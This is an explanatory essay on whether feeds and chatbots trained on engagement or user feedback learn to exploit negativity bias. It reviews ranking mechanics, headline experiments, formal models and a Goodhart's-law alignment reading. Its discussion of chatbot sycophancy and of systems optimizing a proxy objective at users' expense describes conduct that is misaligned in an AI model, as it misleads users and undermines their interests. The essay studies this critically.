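# Do Systems Trained on Engagement Learn to Exploit Human Attention Biases?

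## The claim and the terms it uses

Recommender systems are programs that choose which items a person sees and in what order. They fill the feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, and most rank items mainly by how likely the user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Critics have long argued that a system trained this way will learn to cater to people's weakness for bad news, threats and quarrels, even if nobody at the company wants that. Some suspect chatbots of the same thing, since a company can tune a chatbot on its users' reactions much as it tunes a feed.

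The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People give some negative and threatening material more attention than comparable positive material.
2. Training rewards the system for winning attention.
3. The system can detect which features of an item win it.
4. Therefore the system selects more items with those features or, if it writes its own text, produces more of them.

The claim does not assume intent. A ranking model needs no concept of fear or anger, only past data in which certain words, faces or accounts were associated with clicks.

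Psychologists call the tendency in premise 1 *negativity bias*. Some versions of the argument cover more than negative content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) quotes Brady and colleagues at length. They hold that feed algorithms "systematically exploit human social-learning biases", and their list of favored material covers prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional content, much of which is cheerful. The narrower claim about negative and threatening material is easier to test but also easier to get wrong.

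### How a feed learns from engagement

*Engagement* is any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or watching. It also includes *dwell time*, which is how long the user stays on the item. Companies care about larger outcomes, such as advertising revenue and whether people come back, but a program can't use those to choose between two posts at a given moment. It can use engagement, because every post shown yields a reaction or the lack of one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives this as the reason almost every large platform made engagement prediction the core of its feed. Engagement is therefore a *proxy goal*, a measurable quantity that a company trains a system on in place of the outcome it wants.

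A feed works in four steps, the first of which is to gather candidate posts. X, for example, draws on posts from accounts the user follows and on a second pool of posts from everyone else. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, one neural network represents the user as a list of numbers, another does the same for each post in the second pool, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers are close to the user's.

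Next, a model predicts the probability of each type of engagement for each candidate. Twitter's ranker of April 2023 made ten such predictions per tweet, according to Milli and colleagues, and one of them was the chance that the user would linger for at least two minutes. The feed then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … + other terms

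This sum is the *value function*. Finally, the feed sorts the candidates by score, and the user's responses to them become training data for the next round. *Engagement-based ranking* means any ordering based mainly on such predictions.

The weights matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. The weight on likes stays at 1, and only the weight on replies changes.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
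|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Insult aimed at a rival party | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

With the low weight the photo comes first, and with the high weight the insult does. Nobody in this example wrote a rule in favor of insults. Somebody decided that replies were valuable, perhaps because replies looked like conversation, and the insult happened to draw them. (Real weights have become public in a few cases, through leaks and published code.)

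Real value functions also include much more than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven content-ranking platforms, reports that value functions often have hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. Many of these are *quality signals*, scores for an item that do not depend on the viewer, such as how likely it is to be clickbait or spam. Platforms use some of them to rank *sensitive content* lower, meaning material they regard as offensive or corrosive, such as abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics.

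Premise 2 might be true of the value function but false, or only partly true, of the company. Few dispute that companies profit from attention. A second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes firms tuning feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those measures are proxies for the attention they sell to advertisers. But Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can "maximize" something. The highest is a company-wide goal, often *retention*, meaning whether users keep coming back, which platforms usually measure as daily or monthly active users. The second is team goals over six to twelve months, which the platform checks against a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get the new features. The third is the tests of a week or two that decide whether a change launches, and the fourth is the value function. A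 company can sincerely aim for retention and still ship a change because it raised clicks in a two-week test.

### How user feedback tunes a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program trained to predict text. To tune it on feedback, a company collects answers and users' reactions to them, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, or a choice between two answers. The company commonly trains a second program, the reward model, to predict the reaction from the conversation. It then has the chatbot generate many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on users' choices between two answers. With either method, the chatbot can write the content that users favor, whereas a feed's ranker can only pick from what people have posted.

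It matters which kind of reaction a company records. An *attention signal* is training data about what held a person's attention, such as clicks, dwell time and return visits. An *approval signal* is training data about what a person judged good, such as survey answers, thumbs-up ratings and pairwise choices. Feeds are mostly trained on attention signals and chatbots mostly on approval signals, but either can use both. YouTube surveys viewers about videos, and a chatbot company could reward long conversations.

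Premise 1 is about attention, and applying it to approval would require further argument. People slow down to look at a car crash, but few would rate it positively. Systems trained on approval are best known for a different fault, *sycophancy*, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

### How strong is the bias?

The best-known experimental support for premise 1 comes from Upworthy, a website famous for testing its headlines. Editors wrote several headlines for each story, and the site showed them to visitors at random and recorded which drew the most clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed 12,448 of these trials, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each additional negative word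 raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

Those are relative changes. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39 percent of views, so one more negative word added roughly three clicks per ten thousand views. That effect is small, but a ranking system can act on it if two items are otherwise equal. The result is also more telling than its size suggests, because Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet and its readers still clicked more on negative wording.

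The finding has held up fairly well. Matias (2024), one of the archive's curators, reported that a caching fault had probably compromised random assignment in part of the archive, which put 22 percent of the tests in doubt. Robertson's team reran their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original numbers and then replaced the word counts with tone scores from two language models. They still found the effect of negativity, but not the penalty for positive headlines. Reanalysis can't fix one remaining weakness, which is that the site randomly assigned readers to headlines but editors chose the words in them. An editor who used "awful" may also have made the headline punchier in other ways, and the statistical controls for length and complexity can only partly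 account for that.

The term "negative" is also too broad. Robertson and colleagues found that words of sadness raised clicks, words of fear lowered them, and words of anger had no significant effect. The results for fear and anger fit poorly with an argument about threatening material. Robertson and colleagues suggest that these emotions may instead affect what people share, since sharing is public and clicking is private. If so, a system trained on clicks would learn something different from the same readers than a system trained on shares.

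The evidence for the premise is much stronger when it comes to hostility between groups. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Upworthy trials and found that negativity about out-groups, the groups to which a reader does not belong, raised engagement by 14.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for negativity about in-groups. Hostility toward another political or social group is usually called *out-group animosity*, and it matters more to the debate over feeds than general negativity does.

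All of this comes from one website with an unusual house style. The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* reports on more than 150,000 randomized headline tests from 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative language. Negative language helped on some platforms and hurt on others, and neither the content nor the structure of the platforms explained the difference. Follow-up experiments with 8,369 people suggest that the effect depends on the reader's purpose. People looking for credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, while the same language could add appeal for people looking for enjoyment. If these results survive peer review, Upworthy's readers look like one audience among many, and premise 1 does not hold for readers everywhere.

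People differ as well as websites. *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019) measured the bodily reactions of about 1,100 people in 17 countries as they watched seven BBC stories with sensors on their fingers, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. On average, they reacted more strongly to negative stories, but the difference was not statistically significant in every country, and individuals varied widely. *Negativity Biases Online* (Noh and Soroka, 2025) followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the SmartNews app for six months and found stable differences in how strongly negative news attracted them.

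A personalized feed can exploit a bias that the average person lacks, so this variation does not by itself refute the claim. The feed predicts engagement for each user, and can show grim stories to the people who click on them and recipes to everyone else. An average effect of zero across an audience is compatible with a strong effect on some of its members.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that feeds exploit negativity may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often wrongly presented as evidence for another.

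The *engagement version* of the claim is that hostile content earns more engagement than comparable content that isn't hostile. Headline experiments test this directly. The many correlations from live platforms are weaker evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that posts about the political out-group got about twice as many shares as posts about the in-group. But Milli and colleagues point out that users chose whom to follow, so an angry post may get shares because its author's followers wanted angry posts. The feed may also have shown the post to more people.

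The *amplification version* of the claim is that ranking adds hostile content beyond what users chose to follow. *Amplification* is how much more of a given kind of content a ranked feed shows than a stated baseline feed does. The usual baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An audit collects both feeds for the same person at the same time, so the person's choice of accounts cannot explain the difference. This control matters because people can mistake the effect of viewers' own choices for the effect of ranking. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links, whereas many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations drew them there.

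An audit of this kind measures the whole ranking, including quality signals. If a platform's engagement predictions raise abusive posts in the ranking and its abuse filter lowers them, the comparison might show no amplification even though the engagement predictions are still raising those posts.

In the *exploitation version* of the claim, ranking adds hostile content against what users say they want on reflection. Only this version of the three justifies the word "exploit". A *revealed preference* is what a user's behavior suggests they want, and a *stated preference* is what they say they want when asked. Even a well-designed audit cannot distinguish exploitation from service, because a user might enjoy the angriest posts from the accounts they follow and might pick exactly those if the app offered finer controls.

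To measure this, researchers have to ask people about individual items. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues took ten tweets from the ranked feed and ten from the chronological feed of each of 806 Twitter users, mixed them, and asked whether the person wanted to see more like each one. They also used the answers to build a third timeline from the tweets people said they valued most, to show what a feed based on stated preferences might contain. Surveys have their own bias. Someone who enjoys political fights may not want to admit it to a researcher, so when clicks and answers conflict, we can't tell from the conflict alone which better reflects what the person wants.

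### "Any system" or most systems

The claim is often that *any* system trained on engagement will learn to exploit negativity. One counterexample would disprove this, and the headline tests across 398 platforms, if they hold, could provide several. Where negative wording reduces clicks, a system trained on those clicks would learn to avoid it. The weights in the toy feed above illustrate the same point. The results of formal models of the process also hold only under stated conditions.

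A weaker claim is that engagement training usually tilts a system toward negative and hostile material unless something corrects it. Evidence from a single feed can't establish or refute this, so testing it requires measuring the direction and size of the tilt on many platforms. The claim is compatible with the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on recommendation algorithms, which attributes negativity on Twitter to users and ranking together and rejects blaming only one of them.

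The more general claim that a system trained on attention will tend to find whatever wins attention, negative or not, is safer than either. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, and according to the same essay, clickbait thumbnails spread, including sexualized images. YouTube then moved to predicted watch time, a different attention signal with different weak points. Such a system will almost by definition find something to exploit, but the claim that it will exploit fear or hostility is an empirical prediction that depends on the audience, the posts on offer and the actions the company chose to count.

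## Formal models of selection by engagement

A formal model expresses an argument's assumptions as equations, so anyone can change one and see how that affects the conclusion. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of feeds that learn from engagement, and the simplest useful one is a single line. A model can show what would have to be true for a feed to exploit people's attention, but finding out what a real feed does requires measurement.

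### A worked example

Suppose that every post has two properties. V is its value to the user, meaning what the user would say on reflection that it was worth, and T is how threatening it is. Both follow a bell curve across posts, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For now they are independent, so knowing that a post is threatening tells us nothing about its value. Engagement depends on both:

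E = V + bT

The number b is the strength of the users' bias. If b is 0, users engage only with what they value. If b is 0.5, one extra unit of threat draws as much engagement as half a unit of value. The feed predicts E perfectly and shows the 1 percent of posts with the highest E.

The variance of E is 1 + b², so its standard deviation is √(1 + b²). The top 1 percent of any bell curve averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the selected posts at 2.67√(1 + b²) on E. V supplies 1 of the 1 + b² units of variance and therefore the same fraction of that excess, and bT supplies the rest. Hence, for the selected posts:

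average V = 2.67 / √(1 + b²)

average T = 2.67b / √(1 + b²)

With b = 0.5, the selected posts average 2.38 on value and 1.19 on threat. With b = 2 the two figures swap.

Any b above zero makes the selected posts more threatening than the average post, and there is no safe level below which the effect vanishes. How much value the user loses is another matter. A feed that ranked by value alone would reach 2.67, so the loss is 11 percent when b is 0.5 and 55 percent when b is 2. When b is 0.1, threat rises to 0.27 but value falls by less than 1 percent. For small b, threat grows in proportion to b and the loss of value only in proportion to b². An auditor could therefore find clear amplification of threatening posts in a feed that costs its users almost nothing. (V already includes any distress a post causes the user. Harm to other people is outside the model.)

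Stricter selection raises both averages by the same factor. The 2.67 falls to 1.75 if the feed shows the top 10 percent and rises to 3.37 if it shows the top 0.1 percent. A feed that picks from a larger pool therefore shows posts that are, on average, both more valuable and more threatening.

Independence is a strong assumption, because threatening posts may also tend to be worse posts. If the correlation between V and T is r, the formulas become:

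average V = 2.67(1 + br) / √(1 + b² + 2br)

average T = 2.67(b + r) / √(1 + b² + 2br)

| b | Value if V and T are independent | Threat if V and T are independent | Value if r = −0.5 | Threat if r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | −1.33 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.27 | 2.65 | −1.12 |
| 0.5 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 2.38 | 0 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 2.53 | −0.50 | 2.52 |

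When value and threat are negatively correlated, a weak bias toward threat does not make the feed more threatening than the pool of posts it draws on, because choosing valuable posts screens out threatening ones. With r = −0.5 and b = 0.5, the selected posts are exactly as threatening as the average post, so an audit against a random sample would find no amplification. The bias has still added threat, since a feed ranked by value alone would have scored −1.33 on threat.

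A strong bias does much more damage. When the two properties are independent, the selected posts are always better than average, however large b is. When r = −0.5, they are no better than random posts at b = 2 and worse at higher values of b. A feed leaves users worse off than a shuffled one only if the bias is strong and the threatening posts in the pool tend to be the bad ones. The correlation could also be positive, for example during a flood, when the threatening posts may be the ones worth reading.

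### When more engagement leaves users worse off

The equation E = V + bT doesn't explain why people engage with things they don't value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this by modeling the user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the reflective self thinks ahead and has other things to do. The paper compares the user to a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips while hoping the host won't refill it.

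In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user reads posts one after another. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, a post appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, the content's "span". It gets an average value v from each post until its interest runs out, and nothing from posts after that. For every post, the user also gives up w, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

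A session therefore has two parts. The part that the reflective self wants lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average and earns v − w per post. In the rest of the session the reflective self would like to leave but the impulsive self keeps scrolling, which lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average and costs w per post. Adding the parts gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − w)/(1 − q) − wp/(1 − p)

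The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and does so only if it expects to benefit. Here are some results with v = 3 and w = 1:

| Content | p | q | Posts wanted | Posts not wanted | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Some pull | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Strong pull | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
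| Strongest pull the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| No pull, longer interest | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Two of these rows have sessions of five posts, but the user gains 1 in one case and 10 in the other. A company that records only session length can't distinguish them. If it keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until p passes 0.8, when the user quits and session length drops from six posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the company can vary only p, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero net benefit. The company in the model wants to maximize its users' welfare, but fails because it assumes that their behavior shows what they want.

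They also prove when maximizing engagement fails to maximize user welfare. If the content that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it either has a stronger pull or holds the user's interest for longer but gives less value per post. A long series of instructional videos might do the latter where one short video would have been enough. If no content has much pull and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

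Pull isn't always bad, either. If value rises with pull, as in v = 3 + p, the user benefits most when p is about 0.29. Session length, however, peaks when p is about 0.85, where the benefit is again zero.

These results depend on treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Someone who enjoys an aimless evening of scrolling might object, and no experiment would settle the matter. The model also assumes that users correctly foresee how much they will overuse the app and therefore quit at the right moment. The model does not include threat. The pull could come from outrage, cute animals or cliffhangers, so the model supports the general claim that training on attention finds people's weak points. It supports the narrower claim about threat only if threatening posts have an unusually strong pull.

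How long people stay is one question, and which item they choose is another. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model the choice, and their equation has the same form as the worked example. Each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the item with the highest score:

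choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Dividing by λ turns this into V + bT, where b = (1 − λ)/λ. In the simulations, λ is typically about 0.25, so b is about 3, and enrichment and temptation are weakly anti-correlated. These users have very little self-control, so one might expect ranking by clicks to serve them very badly.

In the model by Anwar and colleagues, ranking by clicks sometimes helped users, because each user also had an alternative to the platform. When the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks left users better off than ranking by their ratings, or even by enrichment itself. If the alternative is online gambling, a cat video that keeps the user watching is better than a lecture that doesn't. When the platform's items were more tempting and less enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks harmed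 users, as when a cat video keeps a student from revising for an exam. The harm from capturing attention therefore depends on what the user would otherwise be doing, and a platform's logs contain little information about that.

Anwar and colleagues propose ranking items by expected consumed enrichment. An item's score is its enrichment times the chance that the user picks it, plus the alternative's enrichment times the chance that the user picks the alternative. The method beat every rival in their tests, but the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes. Another test used real movie ratings from a public dataset but simulated the choices, because the dataset doesn't record what people were offered. Anwar and colleagues say the results fit YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than a scrolling feed, where seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it.

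Users can lose a great deal even with perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose the option they like best. In each round, the platform offers two items, and the user takes one or neither. Everyone moderately likes popular items, while niche items appeal strongly to a few users and bore the rest. The platform doesn't know in advance which users like niche items. If that group is small enough, the platform maximizes engagement by never showing niche items to anyone.

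Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy of showing one item of each type until a user's choices suggest that they don't like the niche. If a platform values the next round 99 percent as much as the present one, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12 percent and raises users' utility by 53 percent. If the platform values only the present round, the policy lowers engagement by 10.6 percent and raises utility by 29 percent.

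The loss occurs without any attention bias, because engagement measures whether users picked something but not how much they liked it. Much of the loss's size comes from an extreme assumption. If 1 percent of users like niche items, the model values a niche item at 99 for those users, compared with 1 for a popular item in the calculation above. The 53 percent is an average over all users, and nearly all of it goes to a tiny minority. Besbes and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with less artificial distributions, as long as few enough users liked the niche items. The neglected minority bears the whole loss, since the majority gets the popular items it prefers.

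### What the feed ends up favoring

None of these models predicts that hostile or extreme content in particular will win unless the modeler adds an assumption about who engages with what.

*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a platform that ranks news items using likes and shares as well as clicks. Users are looking for information about an unknown quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user and each news item has a position on a line, and these positions cluster around the truth. Users can tell which side of the debate an item is on before clicking. Most prefer their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top of the list. After clicking, a user may like or share the item, but only if it is close to their own position, and users with extreme positions are more likely to do so. The platform ranks items by popularity, counting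 each click as 1 and each like or share as an extra η.

When η is large, the most-shared items also get the most clicks, because sharing moves an item up the list and people click more on items near the top. The number of clicks at any point on the line is roughly proportional to the number of items there multiplied by (1 + η × expected shares). In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people read from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, so a platform that profits from engagement would choose a high η.

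The result comes from the assumption that extreme users share more. If moderates shared more, the same formula would shift clicks toward the middle. Germano and colleagues support the assumption with data on more than ten million American Facebook users, among whom shares of political news were concentrated at the ideological extremes. Shares of sport, entertainment and travel stories were not, which suggests that the same weight on shares could polarize a feed of political news but not a feed about football. They also assume that the truth lies near the middle of opinion, so that extreme items are also inaccurate. They acknowledge that the results may change when the truth is far from the line that divides the two camps.

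They also compared surveys from before and after 2018, when Facebook increased the weight on shares and reactions. In Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet for political information became more likely to report extreme positions, relative to people who didn't. That fits the model, though the two groups could have diverged for other reasons.

A post can be extreme without being hostile or frightening. Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, model negativity directly in a simulation of Twitter. They based the simulated users' network and habits on accounts that posted about French politics in autumn 2021. Users scroll and stop at random to read, but a factor representing their negativity bias makes them more likely to stop at negative messages. The further a message's author is from a user in opinion, the less likely the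 user is to share it. After sharing a message, users shift their opinion.

The simulation compares four feeds. One is chronological, and the other three use machine learning to predict which messages a user will share. Of these three, one uses only sentiment data (whether a message is negative, and how often the user has shared negative ones), another uses only popularity data, and the third uses both. All three showed users more negative content than the chronological feed did. The sentiment-only feed showed the most, averaging 26 percent more than the chronological feed.

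Chavalarias and colleagues also report overexposure above 300 percent for some users, but this figure is poor evidence about ranking because similarly skewed feeds also occurred in chronological order. About 3.1 percent of users had a chronological feed at least 3.5 times as negative as the accounts they followed, compared with 2.6 percent under the sentiment ranker.

A separate run used an artificial network of 25,000 users. After two months, users who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the most popular 1 percent as in the whole population. The chronological feed also favored negative users significantly, because readers still stopped at their messages.

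Overexposure appeared as soon as the simulated users had any negativity bias, and its size barely depended on how strong the bias was. This seems to contradict the worked example, where threat grows with b. The likely explanation, at least for the sentiment ranker, is that it had no data on value. A feed that can measure both V and T has to trade one against the other, but one that can measure only T predicts engagement as bT and ranks posts in the same order whether b is 0.1 or 2. Its top 1 percent would average 2.67 on threat and 0 on value. A slight bias in the audience can therefore have a large effect on a feed with crude data, and a better predictor of engagement might show less threatening material than a worse one.

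Chavalarias and colleagues conclude that rankers which only maximize engagement "necessarily" overexpose users to negative content. That is true in their simulation, where they built a bias toward negative content into how users read. Whether it is true of Twitter depends on the calibration, which has some weaknesses. The accounts belonged to unusually active political users, the researchers had no record of which tweets people saw, and Twitter's ranking had already shaped the network they took their numbers from.

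### Where the universal claim fails

The worked example shows three ways in which a system could maximize engagement, or something close to it, without favoring threat.

The signal may contain no bias toward threat, so that b is zero or negative, as the headline tests on 398 news platforms suggest for some audiences. But b depends on both the audience and the signal, so the same readers might have a b of zero for clicks and a high b for shares. Raising η in the model of Germano and colleagues amounts to switching from one signal to the other. The value of b may also change over time, since readers may grow sceptical of alarming headlines, and a system might change its users in ways that raise b.

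The system might also be unable to detect threat. If its data contain no information about T, it can rank only by V, and the average threat of the selected posts stays at zero even when users have a strong bias. Imperfect detection also reduces threat, by more than one might expect. If b is 0.5 and the system relies on an indicator whose correlation with T is 0.5, such as a list of alarming words, the average falls from 1.19 to 0.32. This happens because the weak indicator gets less weight in the prediction and also picks out fewer of the threatening posts.

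But threat also affects other data. The popularity ranker in the simulation by Chavalarias and colleagues had no information about sentiment and still overexposed people to negative messages, because those messages and their authors had collected more shares. Past engagement already contains bT, so a feed that counts reactions to a post picks it up without any data on why people reacted. It is hard to imagine an engagement-based feed without such counts.

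Finally, the company can add a penalty for threat to the objective. Ranking by E − cT gives threat a net weight of b − c, so when c equals b, the feed behaves as if its users had no bias. Real feeds use quality signals for this purpose, but these work only as well as the underlying classifier can recognize the material. If b is 0.5 and the penalty uses the same indicator, with its correlation of 0.5, the company needs a penalty weight of 1 to bring average threat back to zero. The average value of the selected posts then drops from 2.38 in the biased feed to 2.01, because the penalty also removes good posts that merely look threatening. A company might reasonably choose a smaller penalty and tolerate some amplification.

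Germano and colleagues suggest taxing the company for each like or share. The tax would lower the η that maximizes profit, and regulators wouldn't have to judge whether any post is true. It would help only where the feed learns the bias from likes and shares, not where it has learned the same bias from dwell time.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, discuss a different second goal, fairness to users and creators, and recommend including it in the objective that the system optimizes over time. They argue that a one-time correction may not last, because the continuing feedback between users and the ranker can bring the disparity back. A filter for threatening posts could likewise become less effective if the company keeps retraining the ranker on engagement without updating the filter.

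## The alignment reading: proxy goal and intended goal

In most of the models above, the feed maximizes one quantity while users care about another, and the difference causes the harm. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, treat this as one case of a general problem. Any system trained on a proxy goal may serve the intended goal well at first and badly later.

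### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, and all four can occur in a feed.

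*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because an imperfect measure combines the goal with something else, so selecting for the measure also selects for that other thing, as in the worked example with value and threat. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid it, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since one can estimate how much of a high score is noise and discount it. Discounting isn't enough in a feed, because reducing every score by the same proportion leaves the posts in the same order. The company needs a second measurement, such as survey answers, to distinguish a valuable post from a threatening one that gets as many clicks.

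*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among ordinary posts, the ones with more clicks may well be better, but the most-clicked post out of ten million may be a different kind of thing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis that may show this. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, users rated more posts "bad for the world" and fewer "good for the world" than average. Regressional Goodhart with independent noise would have left the top posts better than average. (Reach isn't the same as engagement, though, and "good for the world" isn't the same as good for the user.)

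*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Playing the next video automatically can raise watch time without making any video better. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when other people exploit the measure for their own goals. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. According to Cunningham and colleagues, their main tactic was to repost copied content that had already earned high engagement.

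How much damage this does depends on the size of the rare large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. The worked example used bell curves, which have thin tails, and stricter selection kept raising value as long as value and threat were independent. If a few posts instead drew enormous engagement for reasons unrelated to their value, very strict selection would pick mostly those posts, and their value would be about average. Viral posts make this plausible for social media but don't establish it, because a post can also go viral because it is good.

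### Optimizing an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model to prove when the failure that Goodhart's law warns about must happen. In this model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The designer gives the system an objective that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, past a certain point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

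One of their examples is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and quality of engagement into the objective. With illustrative starting values, and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero, the feed might develop like this:

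| Stage | Revenue | Quality of engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while total utility rises by 4 and then falls by almost 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the process converges, the omitted attributes end up at their lowest possible values, because the system can always reduce them a little more to increase something the objective includes.

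Two conditions must hold for this to push people's wellbeing below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for example, when each further increase in an attribute adds less value and takes more resources. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The feed in the table partly escapes this outcome because its attributes can't fall below zero. If it had started at 1, 1, 1 and 9.8, for a total of 12.8, its users would have ended up better off.

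The harm requires both an incomplete objective and enough optimization of it, so it is only partly right to blame the choice of proxy goal and not optimization. In the table, the same objective helps and then hurts as optimization increases, with nothing else changed. But if the objective had been complete, no amount of optimization would have hurt.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The system can hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Or the designer can keep revising the objective to include whatever people currently care about most at the margin. They prove that small steps then raise utility if the system doesn't waste resources. A company that adjusts its ranking weights every few weeks is doing something similar, but the proof applies only if the person revising the objective cares about every attribute and can observe them all.

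The theorem implies that a system will sacrifice civility if its objective omits civility and civility competes with engagement. Whether the two compete depends on users, and the theorem does not address fear or hostility.

### From ranking weights to society

In the four levels of objective that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish, each level is a proxy for the one above. User welfare and effects on society belong above the company's goal, and each proxy can diverge from the level above it.

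The first is between ranking weights and the launch metric. The ranker mostly scores posts one at a time, whereas a launch test measures what people do with the whole feed over a week or two. Five angry posts might each score high enough for the top position but together make the user close the app. Platforms want to know which weights maximize retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find out. Experiments can try only a few combinations, and estimates from ordinary usage data mix up the effects of ranking with differences between users.

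The launch metric covers a shorter period than the team's goal. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the site some trust over the following months. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments at Facebook and YouTube in which the effect of a ranking change on activity reversed after a normal launch test would have ended.

Team goals can diverge from the company's goal because a holdout test compares viewers who have a feature with viewers who don't. If the feature rewards angry posts and people start writing more of them, both groups see those posts, so the comparison misses much of the effect.

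A company can also meet its own goal at its users' expense. Retention counts people who come back for any reason, and in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users kept coming back up to the point where the app did them no good. Surveys might reveal the harm, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom move satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A company could therefore lower welfare slightly with each of a hundred launches without detecting the loss in any test.

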